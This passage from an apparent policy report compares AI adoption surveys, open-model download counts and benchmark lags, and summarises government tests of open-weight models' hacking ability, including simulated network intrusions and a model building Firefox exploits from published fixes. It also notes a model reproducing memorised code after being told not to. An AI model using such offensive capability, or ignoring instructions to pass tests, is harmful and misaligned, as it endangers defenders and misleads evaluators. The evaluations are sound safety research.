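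Surveys of workers give higher figures still. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, weighted to match official statistics. Respondents are given a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In May 2026, 45% of workers said yes, and 62% of all respondents used it at work or elsewhere. The question sets no time limit, so someone who used ChatGPT at work once last month may reasonably answer yes, whereas the Census Bureau counts only use in the past two weeks.

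Bick and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because people don't always notice the AI inside other software. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026), a Washington policy organisation, raises the same problem about surveys of AI use in general. Such surveys may miss, for example, managers who get an OpenAI forecast through their accounting software. The problem gets worse as vendors add assistants to products that people already have.

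McKinsey's annual survey reports the highest numbers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly nine in ten respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one business function, more than four times the Census Bureau's share of firms. The gap is probably due mainly to who answered. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses between 4 May and 8 June 2026. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, they came from 97 nations, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, a size very few firms reach. About 44% of those who described their own use of AI were top executives, who may know more about the company's plans than about what its staff do.

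The survey is more useful on agents, which few other surveys ask about. It counts as agents only systems that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Among respondents from organisations above $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were "scaling" agents in at least one function, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Chatbots remain more common, with 47% of all respondents saying their organisations were scaling them across the enterprise. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as "scaling", and an organisation can be scaling agents in its IT department even if its shop staff have never used one.

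### Data analysis, coding and the training of users

None of these headline figures separates a statistician who uses ChatGPT to save time from a manager who uses it because they know no statistics. Surveys of individual tasks come closer to making that distinction. Between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they regularly used generative AI for. Of those who analysed data to find trends or relationships, 57.5% regularly used AI for that task. The share was 55.4% for preparing data and 54.6% for designing websites or web applications. No task went above 70%. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people with nearly identical work often differ in whether they use AI at all.

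Use by occupation ranged from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers, with computer programmers at 81% and stockers and order fillers at 15%. These tools may mostly help people who already have technical skills, but the survey could miss new technical work by non-specialists because it lists only tasks that belong to each respondent's occupation. It would count a nurse who has started to write programs with ChatGPT as a user of AI at work, but would not record her programming.

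In principle, the developers' own records could fill this gap, because they include requests for programs no matter who sends them. A 2025 study for OpenAI by Chatterji and colleagues classified about 4% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans as programming and under 1% as data analysis. Anthropic's study from the same year, by Handa and colleagues, classified about 37% of Claude conversations as computing and mathematical work. The two companies evidently had different customers, and neither study describes AI users in general. Both studies also predate much of the growth of coding agents. When OpenAI claimed 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, it claimed just over 2 million for Codex, its coding agent, or about one Codex user for every 450 ChatGPT users.

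A task can account for a tiny share of messages even when a large share of workers use AI for it. If a manager sends ChatGPT 200 messages a month and one is about analyzing a sales spreadsheet, the manager uses AI for data analysis, but only 0.5% of the messages reflect that. For controlling a capability, the number of people who use it at all usually matters more than how often they use it, because one successful request can be enough to cause harm.

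The records contain much less information about who the users are. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with the studies of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot conversations and found that the four sources agreed poorly on which tasks people use AI for, with every pairwise correlation below 0.4. They think much of the disagreement arises because the conversation data lack users' occupations. Each task on the official US list combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job, but software that classifies conversations typically has only the text. The software put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Many of those users were presumably lawyers or researchers improving their own reports. Similarly, a request to fix a Python script might come from a professional programmer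 or from someone who has never heard of Python and pasted in an error message.

Business accounts can give the provider more information about its users. The trade publication TechInformed reports that engineers and technical staff were especially likely to use ChatGPT Enterprise for technical work and debugging, finance and accounting staff for financial and tax tasks, and sales and marketing staff for sales and marketing. That looks mostly like people doing their own jobs faster, which is evidence against the idea that everyone at work has become an amateur programmer. However, job titles don't show what training people have had, and firms that buy enterprise accounts can afford to employ specialists. A grocery with six employees can't afford them, and its manager probably has an ordinary account.

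Answers to the Census Bureau's extra questions show a similar pattern. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Most of these firms used it for three tasks or fewer. Non-specialists surely do some specialist work with AI, but no survey or provider's study cited here measures how common this is.

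### Downloads by country of origin

No provider has a list of users for models that people run themselves, so researchers count downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand obtained monthly download histories from Hugging Face up to July 2025 and have since collected the totals daily with their own software. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. "Chinese" here means that the developer has its headquarters in China, wherever the model is downloaded.

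Other counts give different sizes for the lead. The most quoted share comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. Citing the study, The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that Chinese developers had 44.2% of downloads among popular new models. An analysis from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, also covered by The Decoder, put their share at 17.1% of all downloads over a year. Much of the difference comes from older and more obscure models, many of them from neither country.

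| Source | What it counts | Period | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models on Hugging Face | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| The Decoder, on the Stanford analysis | All downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder, on *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Popular new models on Hugging Face | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |

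Companies and governments announce higher figures. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's models had gained more than 3 billion downloads in six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade-promotion council, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. It gives Qwen about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. The cumulative reading is more likely, since *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, from the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, also attributes that reading to Alibaba. The same article reports a Chinese ministry's claim that all Chinese open models together had more than 10 billion downloads by July. That is almost nine times Lambert and Brand's figure for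 March. Four months of growth can hardly explain the difference, so the ministry presumably counted more models on more platforms.

### Why a download is not a user

Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to the service that hosts the model's files, including requests by programs. A software company that automatically tests its product 50 times a day, fetching a small model each time, would add 12,500 downloads in 250 working days, possibly without anyone putting a question to the model. A bank that downloads a model once, copies it to its own servers and offers it to 10,000 employees would add only one. The count also misses people who use the copies of popular models that cloud companies keep, or who get the weights from someone else on a memory stick. Because downloads can overstate or understate the number of users, no single correction can convert one into the other.

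Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). If they alone had made Qwen's 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, each would have downloaded a Qwen model about 157 times. People can download many models without an account, so the true average is lower, but the total is still so large that automated systems, rather than curious people, probably account for most of it.

Most of the downloads are also of small models. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026), summarising Hugging Face's summer report, puts models with fewer than a billion parameters, or weights, at 83% of downloads for which the size is known, and models with more than 100 billion at 1%. A developer might use the small models to sort emails or label text, and people who fear engineered viruses are not worried about them. Billions of downloads are therefore weak evidence that dangerous capabilities have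 spread.

Few people can run the largest open-weight models themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which describes the Chinese model Kimi K3 as open but not runnable by most who hold it. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful processors, so most people who want to use such a model need a company to host it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. Publishing the weights of the largest models has spread control over access to them among more companies, but has not yet eliminated that control.

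Modified models are slightly better evidence of human interest, since someone has usually chosen to adapt the original. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of new adaptations in February 2026 started from Chinese models. According to Global Times, a think tank counted 1,845 models published by South Korean accounts between January and August 2026, of which 49.3% built on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones. But people who fine-tune and publish a model have some skill. A non-specialist who follows a ten-minute guide and asks a local model about payroll leaves a record of at most one download, and no statistics include the conversation. Researchers can find some self-hosted models by scanning the internet, but not one that accepts requests only from the laptop it runs on.

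### Use that employers don't know about

Unsanctioned use means using AI tools at work without the employer's approval or knowledge. The usual source on it is a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted around the end of 2024 by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Nearly half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, including putting company information into public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI or passed off its output as their own work.

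These figures combine very different kinds of conduct. An employee who lets ChatGPT polish a paragraph and doesn't mention it has hidden their use of AI, and so has one who uploads the customer database to a free account. People may also understate conduct that could get them dismissed, even in an anonymous survey. The answers were collected nearly two years ago, before many employers had bought an AI assistant for their staff. The Gartner survey of cybersecurity leaders is no more reliable, because it counts suspicion as well as evidence.

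The Census Bureau's data from the winter of 2025–26 are newer and come from a much larger sample of businesses, but the Bureau did not set out to measure unsanctioned use. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. At least 5% of firms therefore had workers using AI when the firm itself had not adopted it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* treats this as bottom-up diffusion. The use can't have been secret, because someone at the firm knew enough to report it.

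Comparing this with the survey of workers suggests that employers are unaware of a good deal more AI use. The firms that reported AI use by their workers employed 41% of the workforce that the Bureau covers. In November 2025, according to Allen, about 41% of workers said that they used generative AI for their jobs. For employers to know about all of this use, nearly every employee at those firms would have to use AI, and even among computer scientists the rate is only 87%. The comparison is rough, since the Bureau leaves out farms and businesses without employees, and the two surveys ask different questions. It also can't distinguish forbidden use from use that workers didn't think to mention to their employers. But only large errors could account for the whole gap, and the comparison doesn't rely on workers admitting that they broke a rule.

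### What an employer can do

The most dependable measure is to limit which data each person and each tool can reach. If the shop's AI assistant can open sales totals but not payroll, no clumsy prompt will make it reveal a colleague's wages. Products such as Power BI already have these permissions, and they work whether or not the employee remembers the policy. They don't stop someone from copying a table they are allowed to see and pasting it into a private ChatGPT account. To prevent that, the employer has to block the site, and even then the employee can use a phone to get around the block.

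A register of tools records which products staff use, for what work and with which data, so that the employer knows whom to ask when a vendor changes its terms or suffers a break-in. The register is hard to keep complete, because the AI that EIG describes inside specialised software may arrive in an update that nobody ordered, and staff now also build their own tools. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. A register compiled from invoices would miss whatever they built instead.

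Employers can also approve a good tool and pay for it. This removes the most common innocent reason for breaking the rules, which is that AI makes the work easier, and it moves the conversations to an account where the employer has some control. It probably works only while the approved tool is about as good and as easy to get as the free one. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had constrained their organisations' use of AI. Employees who reach a monthly limit on the approved tool can open a personal account the same day.

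None of this catches a wrong answer from an approved tool, so some employers have a colleague check important work before anyone acts on it. For a sales forecast, the colleague might recompute one month's total from the till records and ask how the tool treated the weeks when the freezer was broken. People without statistical training can find that kind of mistake, but they are much less likely to notice an unsuitable forecasting method. The check is also of very little use if the colleague just asks the same chatbot whether the first answer is right.

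There is almost no evidence that any of this reduces unsanctioned use or its harms. Tinkoff and colleagues find that organisations which credit AI with at least 5% of their earnings are more likely than others to have defined when a person must check a model's output. But only 92 respondents were in that group, they judged their own success, and well-run companies may be more likely both to earn more from AI and to set such rules. Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance and privacy rules may help explain why clerical staff use AI less than their work would predict, which would mean that rules have some effect. They suggest that weaker technical skills may also be a reason, and their data don't show which matters more.

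A large retailer could test without much difficulty whether providing an approved assistant reduces the use of unapproved services. It could give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its branches and compare how much traffic from each half went to unapproved services over the next few months. The test would miss use on personal phones but would still give better evidence than asking people whether they break the rules. In the smallest firms there is little to test, because the manager who might paste payroll data into a chatbot also sets the permissions.

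## Benchmark comparisons of open and closed models

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can score, to estimate the lag between closed and open-weight models. Their estimates for 2026 range from about two to seven months. They differ partly because researchers tested different abilities, and partly because small changes in a score can change the estimated lag by months.

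### How to count a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes this easy to calculate by combining the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The first closed model in Epoch's table to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so the lag was 153 days, or about five months.

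The 153-day lag is not an exact figure, because small changes in Kimi K2.6's score would change it substantially. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.7 points lower, OpenAI's GPT-5 would have matched it in August 2025, and the lag would have been 256 days. If it had scored two points higher, it would have beaten Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been 130 days. Epoch's uncertainty range for the score, 148.4 to 159.3, is much wider than either change, although some of the error probably affects the models being compared alike and cancels out.

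The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, used an index from another testing company, Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. No open-weight model had scored higher by 3 December, so the lag had grown from 64 days to 93. Both numbers are correct, and people can choose between them to make the gap look small or large.

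An average over several releases is steadier than a single comparison. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Government tests of hacking ability

A general index combines mathematics, science and programming, while people who want to restrict models worry about particular dangerous abilities. Of these, governments have compared open and closed models most thoroughly on hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open models lag in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with the frontier, meaning the best models available at a given time.

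The larger part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. UK AISI sorts them by the experience a person would typically need:

| Level | Experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little knowledge of security, like a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
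| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. UK AISI chose the 70 tasks from a set of 96 to compare old models with new ones. When it repeated the test with all 96 tasks and twenty times as many tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

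The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 computers in four sections. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

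UK AISI combines these results into a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025. The new range slightly understates V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

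Later that month, UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

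The agencies also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built around 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The most powerful attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. With lesser achievements included, Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available points, the best result yet for an open-weight model, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

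### Why the estimates disagree

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and three organisations that tested its hacking ability reached different conclusions. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced in April and released only to selected defenders.

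| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| The Straits Times, on NIST's estimate | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

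The estimates that GLM-5.3 lags by four months and by six or seven months may disagree less than they seem to. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its hacking index. Four months before GLM-5.3's release was late April, just after the jump, and six or seven months before was winter, ahead of the jump. A tester who scored GLM-5.3 slightly above the jump would therefore report a much shorter lag than one who scored it slightly below, as with Kimi K2.6 and its 1.7 points.

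CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model was less far behind in hacking than in general ability, the opposite of what the table suggests for open-weight models. Its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released in February, while its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Developers choose what to train a model for, so one good programming model can reverse the order. The lag also varies among harmless abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reading photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

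The choice of tasks can completely hide a gap between models. All five models scored between 97% and 100% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, but on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. CAISI has never published PortBench, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on programming, but CAISI measured it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

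Testers also disagree on what counts as success. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completes 11.5 fewer steps than the leaders on average, but its best attempt reached the end, as theirs did. If it succeeds one time in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). The best attempt is therefore the right measure for a criminal who can practise in private or attack hundreds of small firms. Someone who wants to break into one well-guarded bank needs a reliable model, because the first failure may alert the bank's security team. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a single success among them is compatible with a true rate of 1% or 40%.

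Scores depend on the tester's effort too. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Software that lets a model use tools or divide up a task can matter more. In late 2024 such software raised the average success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40%, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models in its July study. It made no special effort to get the best from them, whereas criminals with months to spare presumably would.

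Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use. This is sensible for a company choosing a product, but it leaves out Mythos Preview, which most people could not use. The preparation window begins with such restricted models, so Raschka's 93 days would be the wrong number for planning defences.

### Whether the gap is widening

UK AISI's July study shows a narrowing gap, but the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out by February, before closed models made their April jumps. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Later evidence gives some reason to think the gap has grown. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag for GLM-5.3 is near the top of UK AISI's range. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag in general ability has also risen, from three months in an earlier edition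 to four, but a one-month rise is weak evidence given the uncertainty in the scores.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it did so and catch up, sometimes by using distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and find that in each era open-weight models caught up with the first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. Three eras make a short series, and the halving can't continue for long because the lag would become too short to train a model in. The idea of cycles is more useful because it explains how one researcher can find a widening gap in October and another a narrow one in December without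 either being wrong.

A lag in days also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323. The closed frontier took 84 days to rise the roughly 14 points from Ergo's score to Kimi's, then gained about 31 more in the following three months. To catch up, the next open-weight model would have to gain many more points than the 93-day lag suggests.

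### The falling price of a given ability

UK AISI also calculated what its tests would cost at the developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

These figures overstate V4-Pro's cost advantage, because its $1.19 attack stalls sooner. Someone could buy 71 such attempts for the price of one with Opus, but if every attempt stops at the same step, the other 70 get no further than the first. UK AISI therefore also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

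Assuming Anthropic's prices have not changed since release, the cost of solving these tasks fell by 60% in four months in the first pair and by 98% in five months in the second. Both falls are much faster than the threefold yearly decline in training costs implied by Pilz and colleagues' estimates. They probably reflect profit margins as well as technical progress, since Anthropic can charge more when nobody else offers a comparable model. Two pairs of models are too few to estimate an annual rate, but they show that when an open-weight model catches up, the number of people who can afford the ability may multiply at once, including some whom a closed model's price might have kept out for years.

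### From the data centre to the home

Companies that host large open-weight models lose control over how people use a model once it fits on a home computer. Whether it fits depends mainly on memory. GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors in a compressed form that stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights alone took up about 700 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in half a byte would still take 350 gigabytes, while the manager's laptop might have 16 gigabytes of memory.

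Epoch's table allows a rough estimate of how long smaller models take to catch up in general ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a powerful workstation, scored 140.8 when it came out in August 2025. The closed model o3-mini had scored 141.6 in January, so the delay was at least six months. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 with 35 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, it would need about 18 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming computer can provide. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April 2025, at least ten months earlier.

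The ten-month estimate may be optimistic, because Epoch tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and heavy compression can make a model worse. The estimate is also weak evidence about hacking ability. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which the governments tested, are far too large for a home computer, and a small model that answers short questions well may fail partway through a 32-step attack. Anyone with money can rent the hardware for a large model by the hour, so running a model at home matters most to people who have little money or don't want any company to see what they are doing.

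### A worked preparation window

Suppose 900 hospitals use software with the same kind of weakness. In January, a developer discovers that its new closed model can exploit this weakness and tells the defenders at once. They can fix the software at 100 hospitals a month, so they need nine months. The damage attackers can do depends on how many hospitals are still vulnerable when an equally capable open-weight model appears, and for how long. Multiplying the two gives the exposure in hospital-months, so one hospital exposed for three months counts the same as three hospitals exposed for one month.

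| Lag | Hospitals still vulnerable at the open release | Time until the last repair | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 500 | 5 months | 1,250 hospital-months |
| 6 months | 300 | 3 months | 450 hospital-months |
| 9 months | 0 | None | 0 |

With a four-month lag, 500 hospitals are exposed at first and none five months later, an average of 250 over that period. In general, if defenders repair *n* systems a month and need *R* months in total, a lag of *L* months leaves an exposure of *n*(*R* − *L*)<sup>2</sup>/2 system-months, as long as *L* is shorter than *R*. In the hospital example, adding two months to the four-month lag removes 64% of the exposure. The difference between UK AISI's four months and Epoch's six to seven therefore matters, even though both seem short.

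Under the same formula, a late start increases the exposure. If the lag is six months but defenders spend the first two arguing about who should pay, the exposure is 1,250 hospital-months, the same as with a four-month lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. In this example, extending a four-month lag by two weeks would cut the exposure by 19%. Real defenders would do better than the formula predicts if they repaired the most important hospitals first, and worse if the last hundred hospitals had computers too old to repair.

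Mythos Preview opened one such window. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights just under five months later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with access to Mythos Preview gained a head start by finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that restricting the model was worthwhile. The number of flaws repaired also matters more than the number found, since attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is repaired.

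Publishing a security fix can help attackers, because the change to the code reveals where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes fixes before shipping them to users. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, while Firefox ships updates once a week. An attack on users who haven't received a fix may therefore come within hours or days of its publication, although defenders need months to find and fix old flaws. The same method failed against Chrome, but Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

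### What a benchmark leaves out

The simulated network has no defenders who might notice an intruder and lock them out, and a model loses no points for setting off an alarm. The builders also made sure that there was a route through the network, and they started the model inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one success that it can attack small, weakly defended companies if someone directs it and provides the initial access. The 32-step test can't be used to estimate how the model would perform against a target with security staff on duty, such as a hospital with a night shift.

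The agencies also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters on requests, to see what the models could do at their best. This is the right way to compare abilities, but it understates how much an open release changes for ordinary users. People without special access could not use Mythos Preview in April or afterwards, so GLM-5.3 was the first model of its kind they could use, even though it was behind the leading models.

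Correct answers can also be misleading. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by repeatedly reproducing code from memory after being told not to. A model that relies on a remembered solution may fail on a new problem. However, GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model.

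Benchmarks cannot show how much harm follows a release. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had changed a month after its release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that an attacker needs to do more than find a flaw. In the Firefox experiment, for example, the attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. One quiet month was weak evidence that the release did little harm, and the later disclosures don't prove that open-weight models caused harm, because defenders with better tools also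 find more flaws.

These tests leave out the user, which is their largest omission for anyone interested in non-specialists. The model works alone in an environment that experts prepared. Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, and each successful attack on Firefox cost only about $1,000 in computing. But they spent more than $100,000 in all, much of it on early experiments and on building a realistic test environment, and they knew what to build. A non-specialist with $1,000 would not know where to begin unless someone with that knowledge had packaged the set-up and passed it on.

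## Controlled trials with non-specialists

To learn what an AI tool adds to its users' abilities, researchers have to test the users. In a randomised controlled trial, they recruit people with similar backgrounds, randomly choose who gets the tool, and set everyone the same task. The difference between the two groups' results is called the uplift. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large uplift probably comes from the tool.

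Suppose 100 shop managers take part in a forecasting trial. Ten of the 50 without an AI assistant produce a usable forecast, as do 15 of the 50 with one. The uplift is 10 percentage points (30% minus 20%), or a ratio of 1.5. A tool that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% triples it but adds only two successes per thousand people. An employer choosing software will care mostly about the percentage-point gain. Someone estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe also needs the ratio, because it multiplies the existing risk.

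The control group in these trials can usually search the internet but not use AI. The trials therefore can't show how much a new model adds to the free ones people already have.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes a 72-hour hacking competition in which about 73% of teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. The teams registered as one kind or the other instead of being randomly assigned, so it is hard to say how much of the 27-point gap the AI caused. People who already had a working AI set-up may have been more skilled or more determined than the rest.

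A model's test score can't replace a trial, because it leaves out the user. A novice has to know what to ask, supply the right details, notice a wrong answer and act on a right one, and can fail at any of these. The score also doesn't show how well the same person would have done with a search engine.

Trials have their own weaknesses. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials. The researchers described models that changed mid-study, control groups that were hard to keep away from AI, and participants whose skill with AI varied widely. The 16 studies they discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. In a trial of 110 people, split evenly, a real rise in the success rate from 20% to 30% would fail the usual test of statistical significance about three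 times in four, so a small trial that finds no significant uplift may have missed a real effect.

### Consultants doing data science

The trial closest to the shop manager's situation took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, in March and April 2024. It used GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, so its scores are out of date. Its design is still useful because it compared novices with trained specialists as well as with each other.

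Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an early draft of the results, describe how they assigned consultants at random to two groups. One group got ChatGPT and a short training in using it for technical problems. The other got a training of the same length in using Google and websites where programmers answer questions. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. Each took two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

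- In the coding task, they wrote Python code to clean and combine two files of customer data and answer a question about them.
- In the statistics task, they judged flawed AI advice on building a model of who would take out a mortgage, interpreted charts and calculated probabilities.
- In the prediction task, they used past football results to estimate how predictable each match was.

Forty-four of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI, and their average score became the benchmark.

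| Task | Consultants without ChatGPT | Consultants with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points below the data scientists | 14 points below |
| Statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below |
| Prediction | 43 points below | 26 points below |

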